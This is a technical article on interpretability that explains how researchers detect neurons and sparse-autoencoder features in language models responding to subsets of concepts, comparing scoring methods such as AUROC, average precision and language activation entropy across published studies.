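# Detecting neurons and features that respond to subsets of concepts in language models

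## Units, concepts and what it means to respond to a subset

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts its billions of numerical weights automatically, and nobody specifies what any internal part should do. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts do after training. They often take a single small component, record how strongly it activates on a large amount of text, and look for a concept that fits the pattern, such as French, past-tense verbs or legal language.

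This works well when the component responds to only one concept, but many components respond to several. For example, one may activate on French, Spanish and Italian and stay near zero on German, Chinese and Japanese. It would be wrong to call it either a French component or a general language component. A method that compares each concept with all the others pooled together can give such a component a low score, or label it with whichever of its three languages scores highest.

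In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey of earlier work, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) distinguish between ranking a model's neurons by how well they match a given concept and finding the set of concepts a given neuron represents. Identifying components that respond to some concepts and not others requires the second approach, but the probing classifiers in the survey (small models trained to predict a concept from activations) are all used for the first.

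### Neurons, and why their activations can be negative

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, which processes each token separately. In the older design the block takes the vector x that represents a token, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix:

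FFN(x) = act(x W₁) W₂

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a neuron as one of this block's intermediate dimensions, meaning one column of W₁ together with the non-linear function that follows it. The block typically has four times as many neurons as x has numbers. A neuron has "fired" on a token if its value is above zero. This rule is natural for blocks that use ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, because the neuron's value is then either zero or positive.

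Most recent models use a gated block instead. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted version, with Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that have it:

FFN(x) = (x W_up ⊙ SiLU(x W_gate)) W_down

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. SiLU(z) is z / (1 + e^−z), which is close to z when z is large and positive, close to zero when z is large and negative, and slightly below zero in between. Each neuron now has two sets of input weights, and its activation is the product of two numbers. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that when the gate input is strongly positive, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the other input. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the model's running representation of the token and a negative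 one subtracts it, so a large negative activation is as much a response as a large positive one.

It also matters where in the gated block a researcher measures activation. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gate value, SiLU(x W_gate), was above zero about 25 per cent of the time, and the full product about 50 per cent. The product's share was near one half for every language, so counting how often a neuron is "on" there reveals very little. The sign can be misleading even at the gate, where between 63 and 72 per cent of the neurons that the paper's method assigned to English alone had a negative average value on English text. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) handles the sign by treating every gated neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative.

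### Sparse autoencoder features

Neurons are not the only candidates. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first, in order to rewrite them as a sum of a few components from a very large stock. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder computes a non-negative number fᵢ(x) for each component i, and a decoder rebuilds the activation vector x from these numbers:

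x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction that belongs to component i and b is a constant vector. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many components at once. Each component is an SAE feature. The three autoencoders in the study had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and on an average token fewer than 300 were active. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so a good deal of what the model represents can fall outside the features altogether.

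An SAE feature avoids the problem of sign because fᵢ is never negative, but it can still respond to several concepts. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues such features, lists one labelled "words and phrases from non-Latin scripts", in particular Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. The label appears to come from an automatic labeller, so it is closer to a hypothesis than a finding. Neurons and SAE features are both units as the term is used below, because each is a single number, inside the model or derived from it, that a researcher can record for every token.

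### Response profiles

A concept, for this purpose, is anything by which someone can label text. Sajjad and colleagues loosely define it as a group of words that share a linguistic property, which covers a suffix, a part of speech or the names of cities. The concept inventory is the fixed list of K concepts on which a researcher tests a unit. The simplest measure of response to concept k is the activation rate, the share of that concept's tokens on which the activation a is above zero (or above some other stated value):

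r_k = P(a > 0 | k)

A unit's response profile is the list of its K rates. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the three most important kinds of profile.

| Unit | French | Spanish | Italian | German | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: single-concept | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| B: subset-responsive | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
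| C: general | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Turning a profile into a set of concepts requires a threshold. At a threshold of 0.30, unit A in the table responds to Japanese only, unit B to three languages and unit C to all six. In *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) apply the same kind of rule to real neurons and ten languages. They call a neuron "language-specific" if it is above the threshold for one language, "language-related" for two to nine, and "general" for all ten. They set the threshold at the top 5 per cent of all the activation rates in the model. The choice of threshold can change how a unit is classified. At 0.60, for example, unit B responds to Spanish only.

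The activation threshold has a similar effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B with the features of transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that approximate what a feed-forward block does. They scored both on how distinguishable the texts that activate them are. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse on texts drawn from the whole range of activations. So a neuron may well appear to respond to a subset of concepts when every activation above zero counts, but to a single concept when only the highest activations count.

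### How many subsets there are

Each of K concepts is either in a unit's set or out of it, which gives 2^K possible sets. Excluding the empty set and the full set leaves 2^K − 2, which is 62 for six languages, 1,022 for ten concepts and 1,048,574 for twenty. K of these sets contain a single concept, so with ten concepts a unit can be subset-responsive in 1,012 ways. A method that tests only one concept at a time covers just 10 of the 1,022 sets.

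The growth is a computing problem first, since nobody wants to score a million sets for each of several hundred thousand neurons. As statistics it is less frightening than it looks. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive how far the measured agreement between a neuron and a candidate concept can stray from the true agreement. For plain accuracy on n independent inputs, with |C| candidates and a permitted error probability δ, the margin that holds for all candidates at once is

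√( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

The number of inputs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If every subset counts as a separate candidate and δ = 0.05, going from 10 candidates to 1,022 requires about 1.8 times as many inputs for the same margin of error, and going from 20 to 1,048,574 requires about 2.6 times as many. Similar subsets can still be hard to tell apart. If Italian is rare in the test text, {French, Spanish} and {French, Spanish, Italian} will fit a unit almost equally well, and a small margin of error on each score will not settle which is right.

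### The label depends on the list

Unit B is subset-responsive on the six languages in the table. Put "Romance language" on the list in place of French, Spanish and Italian, and it is a single-concept unit. Test it on those three languages alone and it is general. Keep French as the only Romance language, and it becomes a French unit. None of these labels is a mistake, but each describes a unit and an inventory together, and a count of subset-responsive units means little without the list behind it. (If the list has both "Romance" and "French" on it, the concepts are nested and many of the 2^K − 2 sets no longer make sense, which is one reason to test features against known hierarchies.)

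The choice of languages affects which subset a unit appears to respond to. Zhang and colleagues include French and Spanish among their ten languages but no other Romance language, so a unit for the whole family would look like a unit for just those two. Feldhus and Kopf raise the more basic worry that any fixed list may leave out something the model has learned.

### A shared property, or unrelated meanings

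A unit can respond to several concepts because they have something in common. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, measured the overlap between the sets of neurons tied to different languages in SeaLLMs3 7B, a multilingual model. Chinese and Japanese, which share written characters, had neurons in common. So did Italian, French and Portuguese, while Indonesian and Malaysian overlapped strongly. Explanations for these overlaps are plausible guesses based on what linguists know about the languages. The researchers were surprised that Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili also overlapped. These languages are not closely related, but all are scarce in training data. They may share neurons because of this scarcity, or the neurons may just be less specialised than the rest.

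Other units respond to things that seem unrelated. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. This is a slightly subjective observation, because the inputs may have a common meaning that the observer hasn't found.

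Superposition is the best-known explanation for why one neuron can respond to several concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data and found that they can represent more properties than they have dimensions, provided the properties are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. The network assigns the properties to directions that are not quite at right angles, so they interfere a little. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, sparsity keeps most of the potential collisions from happening at the same time. When there are more properties than neurons, some neurons must help represent several.

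Researchers disagree about how firmly polysemanticity points to superposition. Feldhus and Kopf call polysemanticity a consequence of superposition. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call superposition "one hypothesised cause", and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list it among the field's core hypotheses. The cautious wording is better, because a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent just two properties, along directions at 45 degrees on either side of the first neuron's axis. The first neuron then has the value 0.71 for either property, so it responds to both, although there are no more properties than neurons and hence no superposition.

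If the same two neurons represent three concepts, at 60, −60 and 180 degrees from the first neuron's axis, the first neuron's values are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. It is above zero for two of the three, this time because of superposition. A neuron in another model that detects a single trait shared by the first two concepts, and whose value drops when the third appears, could produce the same three numbers. More data on the same three concepts would not distinguish the two cases.

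Different data might show whether a Chinese–Japanese unit responds to the characters the two languages share. If it does, it should be active on Japanese text that contains them and much less active on Japanese written only in the phonetic kana script. Equal activity on both would be evidence against the script explanation. Such tests need inputs that split one of the inventory's concepts or lie outside the inventory, and someone has to think of the right property beforehand.

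### What a complete answer contains

Researchers who claim that a unit responds to a subset of concepts should identify the unit precisely enough for someone else to record the same activation values. For a unit in a gated block, this includes stating where in the block they read the activation and how they treat negative values. They should also list every concept the unit responds to, and give the inventory of concepts they tested and the threshold they used to count a response.

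The set of concepts reported for a unit should also come with a measure of uncertainty, because a different sample of text may give a different set. Yan and colleagues resample the test data many times and collect the concepts that rank highest. The resulting list has a guaranteed probability of containing the true concept, provided the true concept was among the candidates. The concepts on the list are alternatives, of which one is supposed to be right, but they could easily be misread as a set that the unit responds to, such as three languages. Their experiments use vision models, although the framework also covers SAE features.

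As Sajjad and colleagues stress, activation statistics cannot show whether the model uses a unit, since a unit may track a concept without affecting any output. The usual test is ablation, which replaces the unit's activation with zero or a reference value and measures how much worse the model performs. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, almost no neurons in Llama-3.1-8B qualified as Chinese-only, and replacing their activations with the average for other languages raised the model's prediction error on Chinese Wikipedia text (its negative log-likelihood) by only 0.01. Doing the same to the neurons assigned jointly to Chinese and Japanese raised it by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Anyone who had looked only for single-language neurons would have concluded that the model has almost nothing dedicated to Chinese. However, the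 experiment ablated all 232 neurons in the joint group together, so it does not show how much any one of them contributes, and a group of that size has too many combinations to test them all.

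## How one-versus-rest scores treat a unit that responds to several concepts

Many methods use a one-versus-rest score to look for single-concept units. The score measures how well a unit's activation separates inputs for one concept from all other inputs. Such scores count a response to a second concept as an error, but the size of the penalty varies considerably between them.

### Four ways to score a unit

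The simplest score is the mean difference, a unit's average activation on the target concept minus its average on everything else. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the established ways to rank neurons and also uses it to discard unpromising neurons before running slower methods. The mean difference depends on the scale of the activations, so a fair comparison between units requires putting them on a common scale first.

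The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a standard measure of classifier performance. It equals the probability that a random input from the target concept activates the unit more than a random input from outside the concept, counting ties as half. A unit that carries no information about the concept has an AUROC of 0.5.

Average precision (AP) also depends only on the order of the activations. The researcher ranks all inputs from the highest activation to the lowest, and goes down the list. At each of the n ranks that hold a target input, precision is the share of inputs so far that belong to the target. AP is the average of these n values:

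AP = (1/n) Σᵢ (precision at the rank of the i-th target input)

The chance level of average precision (AP) is the target's share of the data, or 0.1 for one of ten equally common concepts. In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) used AP to find what they call expert units. They treated each unit's highest activation in a sentence as a classifier score and computed the unit's AP for 1,641 word meanings, covering 414,720 units in GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI model. As they forced more of the best units for "bird" to be active, the model wrote more about birds, and with 200 units forced it mostly repeated the word.

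A sparse probe is a linear classifier that predicts the target concept from only a few units. The researcher either limits the probe to at most k units or adds a training penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and the selected units are those with nonzero weights. Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes for more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models, with k from 1 to 256. They turned each category into a set of one-versus-rest problems and judged the probes mainly by F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of target inputs that the probe correctly identifies).

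### A perfect three-concept unit against a noisy one-concept unit

Suppose an inventory has K equally frequent concepts, and a unit has activation 1 on every input from m of them and 0 on all other inputs. What is each score when the target is one of those m concepts?

The unit's average on the target is 1. Of the other K − 1 concepts, m − 1 also activate it, so its average on the rest is (m − 1)/(K − 1), and

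mean difference = 1 − (m − 1)/(K − 1) = (K − m)/(K − 1)

The same share of the other inputs ties with the target inputs, and each tie costs half a point:

AUROC = 1 − (m − 1) / (2(K − 1))

In the ranking, the inputs from all m concepts are tied at the top. If their order is random, about one in m of them is a target input however far down the researcher looks, so

AP ≈ 1/m

For ten concepts and a unit that responds to three of them, the mean difference is 0.78, the AUROC 0.89 and the AP 0.33.

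Now take a noisy unit that fires on 60 per cent of one concept's inputs and on nothing else. Its mean difference is 0.60. Its AUROC is 0.80, because 60 per cent of the target inputs beat everything else and the other 40 per cent tie. For AP, the inputs on which it fires all have precision 1 and contribute 0.60. The remaining target inputs are scattered among the zeros and contribute about 0.09, which makes 0.69. (Treating all tied inputs as a single block gives 0.64 instead.)

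| Unit and target | Mean difference | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-concept unit, scored against one of its concepts | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Noisy one-concept unit, scored against its concept | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Three-concept unit, scored against all three together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

AP ranks the noisy unit far above the three-concept unit, even though the noisy unit misses two fifths of its only concept's inputs and the three-concept unit never misfires. A one-concept unit could fire on as little as 21 per cent of its concept's inputs and still match the three-concept unit's AP of 0.33. AUROC and mean difference both rank the three-concept unit above the noisy one. These two scores always agree on the ranking of units that are either on or off, because AUROC is then (1 + mean difference)/2. Both scores rank a unit that responds to five of the ten concepts just below the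 noisy unit, with a mean difference of 0.56.

The gap between the scores widens as the number of concepts grows. With 100 concepts instead of ten, the three-concept unit has a mean difference of 0.98 and an AUROC of 0.99, both nearly perfect, but its AP is still 0.33.

A researcher who selects units by AP will probably miss a French–Spanish–Italian unit. One who selects by mean difference or AUROC will probably find it while looking for French, and may well call it a French unit. Neither search identifies the full set of three languages. Scored against that set, the unit has an AP of 1, while the noisy unit stays at 0.69. Because researchers don't know the set beforehand, other methods use the unit's whole response profile, for example by computing the entropy of its activation rates, or search over groupings of concepts.

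Real activations are graded, which can make a shared unit look even more like a specialist. Suppose a unit's activation is always highest on French, then Spanish, then Italian, and is zero on the other seven languages. Its AP is 1 for French, 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31 for Spanish, and 1 − 2 ln 1.5 ≈ 0.19 for Italian. Judged by AP, the unit detects French perfectly and has no special connection to Spanish or Italian. Its AUROC values for the three languages are 1, 0.89 and 0.78, so someone who checks all ten scores can still see that it responds to Spanish and Italian.

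### What a probe does with the shared unit

A probe that uses one on/off unit can make only two predictions, one for when the unit fires and one for when it doesn't. When the three-concept unit fires, the input has a one in three chance of belonging to the target. An ordinary probe never predicts the target because this probability is below one half, so its recall and F1 are both zero.

The result changes if the researcher balances the classes, so that target inputs carry as much total weight as all the others. Each target input then counts nine times, and the probe's estimated probability of the target when the unit fires rises to 9/11, or 0.82. The probe now predicts the target every time the unit fires, with a recall of 1, a precision of one third and an F1 of 0.50. Balancing can therefore determine whether the shared unit is visible in the scores, but the noisy unit still ranks higher,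 with an F1 of 0.75 with or without balancing.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a neuron with high recall but low precision may be polysemantic, or may represent something more general than the target. They found a neuron of this kind in Pythia 6.9B while probing for passive verbs. It was active on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. The low precision was a sign that the neuron responded to other concepts, but they had to examine its activations on other words to find out which. All the neurons they found for compound words such as "social security" also had high recall and lower precision, and fired on many unrelated phrases.

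Probes that combine several units can make better use of units that respond to more than one concept. If one unit responds to French, Spanish and Italian, and another to French, German and Dutch, only French activates both. A probe for French can add the two activations and separate French perfectly from the other languages, even though neither unit is specific to it. A sparse probe may therefore select units that selection by AP would exclude, but the full set of concepts each unit responds to has little to do with why the probe selects it.

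### The other inputs matter as much as the formula

The value 1/m holds only if the concepts are equally frequent. More generally, if an on/off unit fires on all n₊ target inputs and on a share q of the n₋ other inputs, then

AP ≈ n₊ / (n₊ + q n₋)

The choice of the other inputs, usually called negatives, controls q. For most word meanings, Suau and colleagues used negative sentences that lacked the word, but for 297 others, which they call homograph concepts, the negatives contained the same word with a different meaning. A unit might respond to "lead" both as a metal and as an advantage in a race. Its AP for the metal is close to 1 if the negatives lack the word, but about 0.5 if they are an equal number of sentences about leads in races. In RoBERTa large, a language model from 2019, nearly all word meanings had a unit with an AP above 0.90 when the negatives lacked the word, but many homograph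 concepts had none. This fits the idea that many of the "experts" respond to a word whatever it means. Suau and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater difficulty of telling meanings apart, and suggest that this may take a set of units.

In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) used the method to test whether concepts that people consider similar share expert units in Pythia models. For each concept, they compared 400 sentences about it with 1,000 sentences drawn from all the other concepts. They illustrate the sampling with a hypothetical set of 1,000 concepts. In that case, the negatives for "cat" would include only about two sentences about any two other animals. A unit that responds to "cat" and those two animals would have an AP of 400/402, or 0.995, for "cat", and it would pass even their strictest cut-off, 0.9, for all three animals.

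That solves the problem for small sets but also admits very general units. At the loosest cut-off, 0.5, an on/off unit could fire on 400 of the 1,000 concepts and still qualify as an expert for all 400. The overlap between expert lists matched human similarity judgements best at this cut-off, with a correlation of 0.79 in the largest model (people's judgements correlate with one another at 0.84). Units that respond to broad classes of concepts may contribute to this result, since similar concepts are likely to share many classes. In a pilot study on GPT-2, Fedzechkina and colleagues found that doubling the negatives to 2,000 made the lists less stable at high cut-offs. One explanation they offer is that a larger sample contains more sentences related to the target.

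Harada and Hamada (2026) used the opposite design to study personality concepts in *Psychological Concept Neurons*. They took the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire, each belonging to one of the "Big Five" domains of personality, such as Extraversion or Agreeableness. For each domain, they computed the AP of every unit in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using all the statements from the other four domains as negatives. An on/off unit that responds to two domains gets an AP of about 0.5 for each, compared with 1 for a perfect single-domain unit.

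When they compared the top 10 per cent of units for each domain, every pair of lists overlapped far less than random lists would. They took this as a sign that many of these units are associated mainly with one domain. But they noted that their procedure is designed to find units that distinguish one domain from all others, not units that respond to a combination of domains.

The low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores themselves reduce overlap. A unit's high average on Agreeableness statements raises the "rest" against which Conscientiousness is compared. If a unit's five domain averages were independent noise, its mean differences for any two domains would have a correlation of −1/(K − 1), or −0.25. With normally distributed noise, lists of the top 10 per cent would then overlap a little under 0.4 times as much as random lists. AP is a different score, but one domain's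 statements can move up a unit's ranking only if other domains' statements move down, so the effect should go in the same direction. Overlap well below chance is therefore roughly what we should expect from a closed list of five concepts, even if no unit is dedicated to any of them.

The same experiment gives some evidence that traits share units. Extraversion's list overlapped with the others more than most lists did. When Harada and Hamada forced the units for Agreeableness or Negative Emotionality on, the model often answered "Extraversion" instead. They suggest that the intervention may have activated shared circuitry. That is plausible, but each intervention changed about 30 per cent of the model's units, so we can't tell from the result which ones were responsible.

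### Intersecting the lists

An obvious fix is to keep the one-versus-rest scores, list the best units for each concept, and look for units on several lists. In an early version of this, Suau and colleagues (2020) listed the top 1 per cent of units for each word meaning. For each pair of meanings, they divided the number of units on both lists by the number on either. In RoBERTa large, "chair" (the seat) and "table" scored 0.46, so about 63 per cent of each list was also on the other. Two random lists of this size would score 0.005. Of the other words, "fellow" and "director" shared the most units with "chair" in the sense of a professorship. The method worked well here partly because each meaning had its own negative examples, so furniture words were seldom used as negatives for one another.

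Fedzechkina and colleagues intersected four lists of experts at a time. Of the experts shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42 per cent were also experts for "animal". Across ten such families, from occupations to sports, the share ranged from 32 to 76 per cent, compared with at most 15 per cent in their baselines. This is good evidence that some units respond to a whole family of concepts. It doesn't identify every concept a particular unit responds to, since a unit on all five animal lists could also be on the lists for vehicles and vegetables.

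With a closed inventory, the cut-off can make intersecting the per-concept lists fail completely. If the concepts are equally frequent, an on/off unit passes an AP cut-off of τ only if it responds to at most 1/τ concepts. At a cut-off of 0.5, a unit that responds perfectly to three concepts has an AP of 1/3 for each, so intersecting the three lists finds no such units, however many the model has.

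Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 recovers the three-concept unit but still excludes units with four concepts, whose AP is 0.25. It also admits one-concept units that fire on as little as 18 per cent of their inputs. And it misclassifies the graded unit described above as a French–Spanish unit, because that unit's AP was 1 for French, 0.31 for Spanish and 0.19 for Italian. The same unit would count as a one-concept unit at a cut-off of 0.5 and a three-concept unit at 0.15.

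Fixed-length lists avoid an absolute cut-off, but whether a unit is included then depends on the other units' scores. If a model has enough noisy French units with an AP of 0.69, they will fill the French list, and a shared unit at 0.33 will be left out. The overlap between lists also depends on their length. Harada and Hamada's lists barely overlapped at 10 per cent of the units, but for their interventions they used lists of 30 per cent. Five lists of that length have one and a half times as many places as there are units, so at least one unit in eight must be on two or more of them, whatever the units respond to.

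In Fedzechkina and colleagues' study, the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, had fewer expert units than the larger ones. At high cut-offs, many of its intersections were empty, and its overlaps matched human judgements less well. The lists alone don't show whether a small model shares few units or has shared units that score just below the cut-off.

### Part-of-speech features as counter-evidence

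One-versus-rest selection can still reveal shared units. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, studied 17 parts of speech, such as nouns, determiners and punctuation, in English text. They passed activations from near the last layer of Llama-3-8B through a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features. For each part of speech, they trained a sparse one-versus-rest probe with balanced class weights and ranked the features by their positive weights. They then selected features from the top of each ranking until at least one selected feature was active on 95 per cent of that category's words.

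This left 498 features, of which about 60 (12 per cent) were on the lists of two or more parts of speech. A classifier that used only these 498 features identified parts of speech with a cross-validation accuracy of 0.87, about as well as one that used every feature. With 498 random features, the accuracy fell to 0.24. Some features had high weights for three categories at once, for example auxiliary verbs, conjunctions and particles, or determiners, pronouns and punctuation. Bondielli and colleagues suggest that such features may have several functions.

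Balanced weights probably helped, for the reason given above, and so did being able to combine features. AP scores each unit alone, without balanced weights.

The share of features that respond to a subset of the categories could be higher or lower than 12 per cent. The 17 lists have about 570 places in total, so the shared features are on little more than two lists each on average. But each list stops as soon as it covers 95 per cent of a category's words, which took only four features for coordinating conjunctions. A fifth feature that responds to conjunctions and to something else would not appear on that list. The lists may also include features that don't respond to the category on their own, because a positive weight in a probe with thousands of features doesn't prove that they do.

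Activity on new text suggests that categories share features much more often than the lists imply. Bondielli and colleagues checked how often each category's group of features was active on words from every other category. For most parts of speech, a typical word activated its own group and about two or three others. Some of this overlap follows from grammar and spelling, since "drink" can be a noun or a verb and "after" a preposition or a conjunction. Other overlap is unrelated to parts of speech. In a set of simple test sentences, several features were active on whichever word came first, and when the researchers put "1." in front of sentences beginning with "I", the activity moved from the pronoun to the number.

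These results come from one model and one autoencoder, although the number of selected features was similar at two earlier layers. Bondielli and colleagues did not ablate the features, so their results do not show whether the model uses them to process grammar.

### Number neurons that a selection rule hid

A selection rule can also hide a whole population of units for other reasons. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) checked several reported similarities between language models and brains in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. One similarity concerned neurons that respond to numbers. Some neurons have a bell-shaped response, which peaks at a certain number and falls off on both sides, while others have a monotonic response, which rises or falls steadily as the numbers get larger.

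One study gave language models the numbers from 1 to 40 and first ranked neurons by the linear correlation between activation and number. None of the top 30 neurons in any model had a bell-shaped response. This result reflects the ranking more than the models. A neuron that is active only on the numbers from 16 to 25 has a correlation of exactly zero with the number, because its range is centered on the middle of the scale. If the 40 numbers are the concept inventory, this neuron is a subset-responsive unit with ten concepts, but the ranking gives it the same score as a neuron whose activation does not depend on the number.

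Wu and colleagues then ranked the neurons by how well a quadratic curve, which can have a peak, predicted their activations on numbers left out of the fit. With this ranking, they found hundreds to thousands of bell-shaped neurons in every model among those that tracked numbers well. Their share of the top 30 ranged from zero in several models, mostly from the Qwen family, to 43 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B. The exact shares depend on how much better than a straight line the curve has to fit.

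The bell-shaped neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models also seem to respond to more than particular digits. Their response curves for numerals and the matching number words, such as "17" and "seventeen", were similar, with average correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for random neurons. The similarity was mostly weaker in Qwen.

This is only analogous to one-versus-rest selection, because numbers have an order and languages and parts of speech don't. A quadratic curve can also miss neurons. For example, it would poorly fit a neuron that responds to 5, 17 and 36.

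The choice of ranking rule also affected the audit's results on language neurons. Wu and colleagues first ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's prediction error and ablated the top-ranked ones. Removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons had a clear selective effect on English in only five. They repeated the test in nine models, ranking neurons by the difference in activation between the two languages, which is a mean difference with K = 2. The selective effect was then significant in seven of the nine models for Chinese and seven for English. The first results suggest that Chinese has its own neurons and English mostly doesn't, a difference that the second results don't support.

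## Neurons shared by some languages but not all

Researchers who study multilingual models have mostly started by looking at how a neuron responds to every language, instead of scoring one language against the rest. Their results leave little doubt that many neurons are active in several languages and inactive in others. Findings about how many such neurons there are, and whether they follow language families, depend heavily on how each study counts them.

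### The entropy of a response profile

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which most later studies use, adapt or criticise. They run text in K languages through a model and record a neuron's activation rate r_k in each. (In gated blocks, they read the activation at the gate.) Dividing each rate by the sum of all the rates gives shares that add up to 1, and LAPE is the entropy of those shares:

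p_k = r_k / Σⱼ rⱼ

LAPE = −Σₖ p_k ln p_k

Entropy is zero when one language has the whole share and highest when all languages have equal shares. A neuron with the same rate in m languages and a rate of zero in the others has a LAPE of ln m. For seven languages the values are:

| Number of languages with equal rates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 | 1.95 |

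Tang and colleagues keep the neurons with the lowest values. A neuron active in two languages has a fair chance of being kept, although it ranks behind every neuron active in only one. A neuron active in five or six of the seven languages scores almost as high as one active in all seven, so a strict cut-off will exclude it.

A little background activity can change this order. Suppose a neuron has a rate of 0.60 in Japanese and 0.05 in each of the other six languages. The six small rates make up a third of the total, and the neuron's LAPE is 1.23. A neuron with equal rates in three languages and zero in the rest has a lower LAPE, 1.10, so we can't infer the number of languages from the score.

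LAPE also does not identify which languages a neuron responds to. A French–Spanish neuron and a Chinese–Japanese neuron both score 0.69. Nor does the score depend on the overall level of activity, so a neuron that fires on 0.6 per cent of French tokens and on nothing else gets a perfect score of 0.

A threshold on the activation rates deals with both problems. Tang and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of all the rates in the model, which was 0.515 in the largest model they tested. They drop any neuron that stays below the threshold in every language, keep the 1 per cent with the lowest LAPE, and assign each one to every language in which its rate exceeds the threshold. With that threshold, a neuron with rates of 0.60 in French and 0.50 in Spanish would be assigned only to French, even though its LAPE is that of a two-language neuron.

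The formula also works for sparse autoencoder features. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called SAE-LAPE, which Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues used to find language features, mostly in the middle and late layers.

### "Language-specific" neurons with more than one language

Tang and colleagues applied LAPE to three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 and to the open multilingual model BLOOM-7B. They used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each language: English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and, for LLaMA-2 only, Japanese. They classified about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons in LLaMA-2 70B as language-specific.

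Many of these neurons belong to more than one language. The lists for the seven languages have 34,527 entries in total, an average of 1.5 languages per neuron. If no neuron is on more than two lists, half of the "language-specific" neurons are shared. Chinese and Japanese share about 25 per cent of their neurons, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters the two languages have in common.

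Ablation results fit this overlap. GPT-4 graded the 70B model's answers to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Setting the French neurons to zero lowered the grade for French from 4.19 to 2.50, and setting the Spanish neurons to zero lowered it almost as much, to 2.57. Setting the Chinese neurons to zero lowered it only to 3.56. French and Spanish probably share neurons that matter to both, but the experiment never removed the shared neurons separately from the rest of each list.

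Tang and colleagues also conclude from ablation results for different model sizes that neurons in larger models tend to serve a single language, but their counts don't show this. For LLaMA-2 7B, their tables list about 5,000 language assignments for about 3,500 neurons (1 per cent of the total). That is an average of 1.4 languages per neuron, slightly lower than in the 70B model.

In LLaMA-2 70B, the second of the 80 layers has about 7,000 places on the lists. Layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert each language into a common representation and the late layers convert it back into words. BLOOM has no early peak, and the first 20 of its 30 layers have fewer than 80 places in total.

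### Four types of neuron for each input

LAPE has no separate class for neurons that respond to several languages. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) added one in *Sharing Matters*, but they classify neurons separately for each input. They give a model the same prompt in up to ten languages and record each neuron's activation at the last token, where the model predicts the start of its answer. They count a neuron as active if its activation is above zero. An "all-shared" neuron is active in every language, a "specific" neuron in exactly one, and a "non-activated" neuron in none. The rest are "partial-shared", so they are subset-responsive for that prompt.

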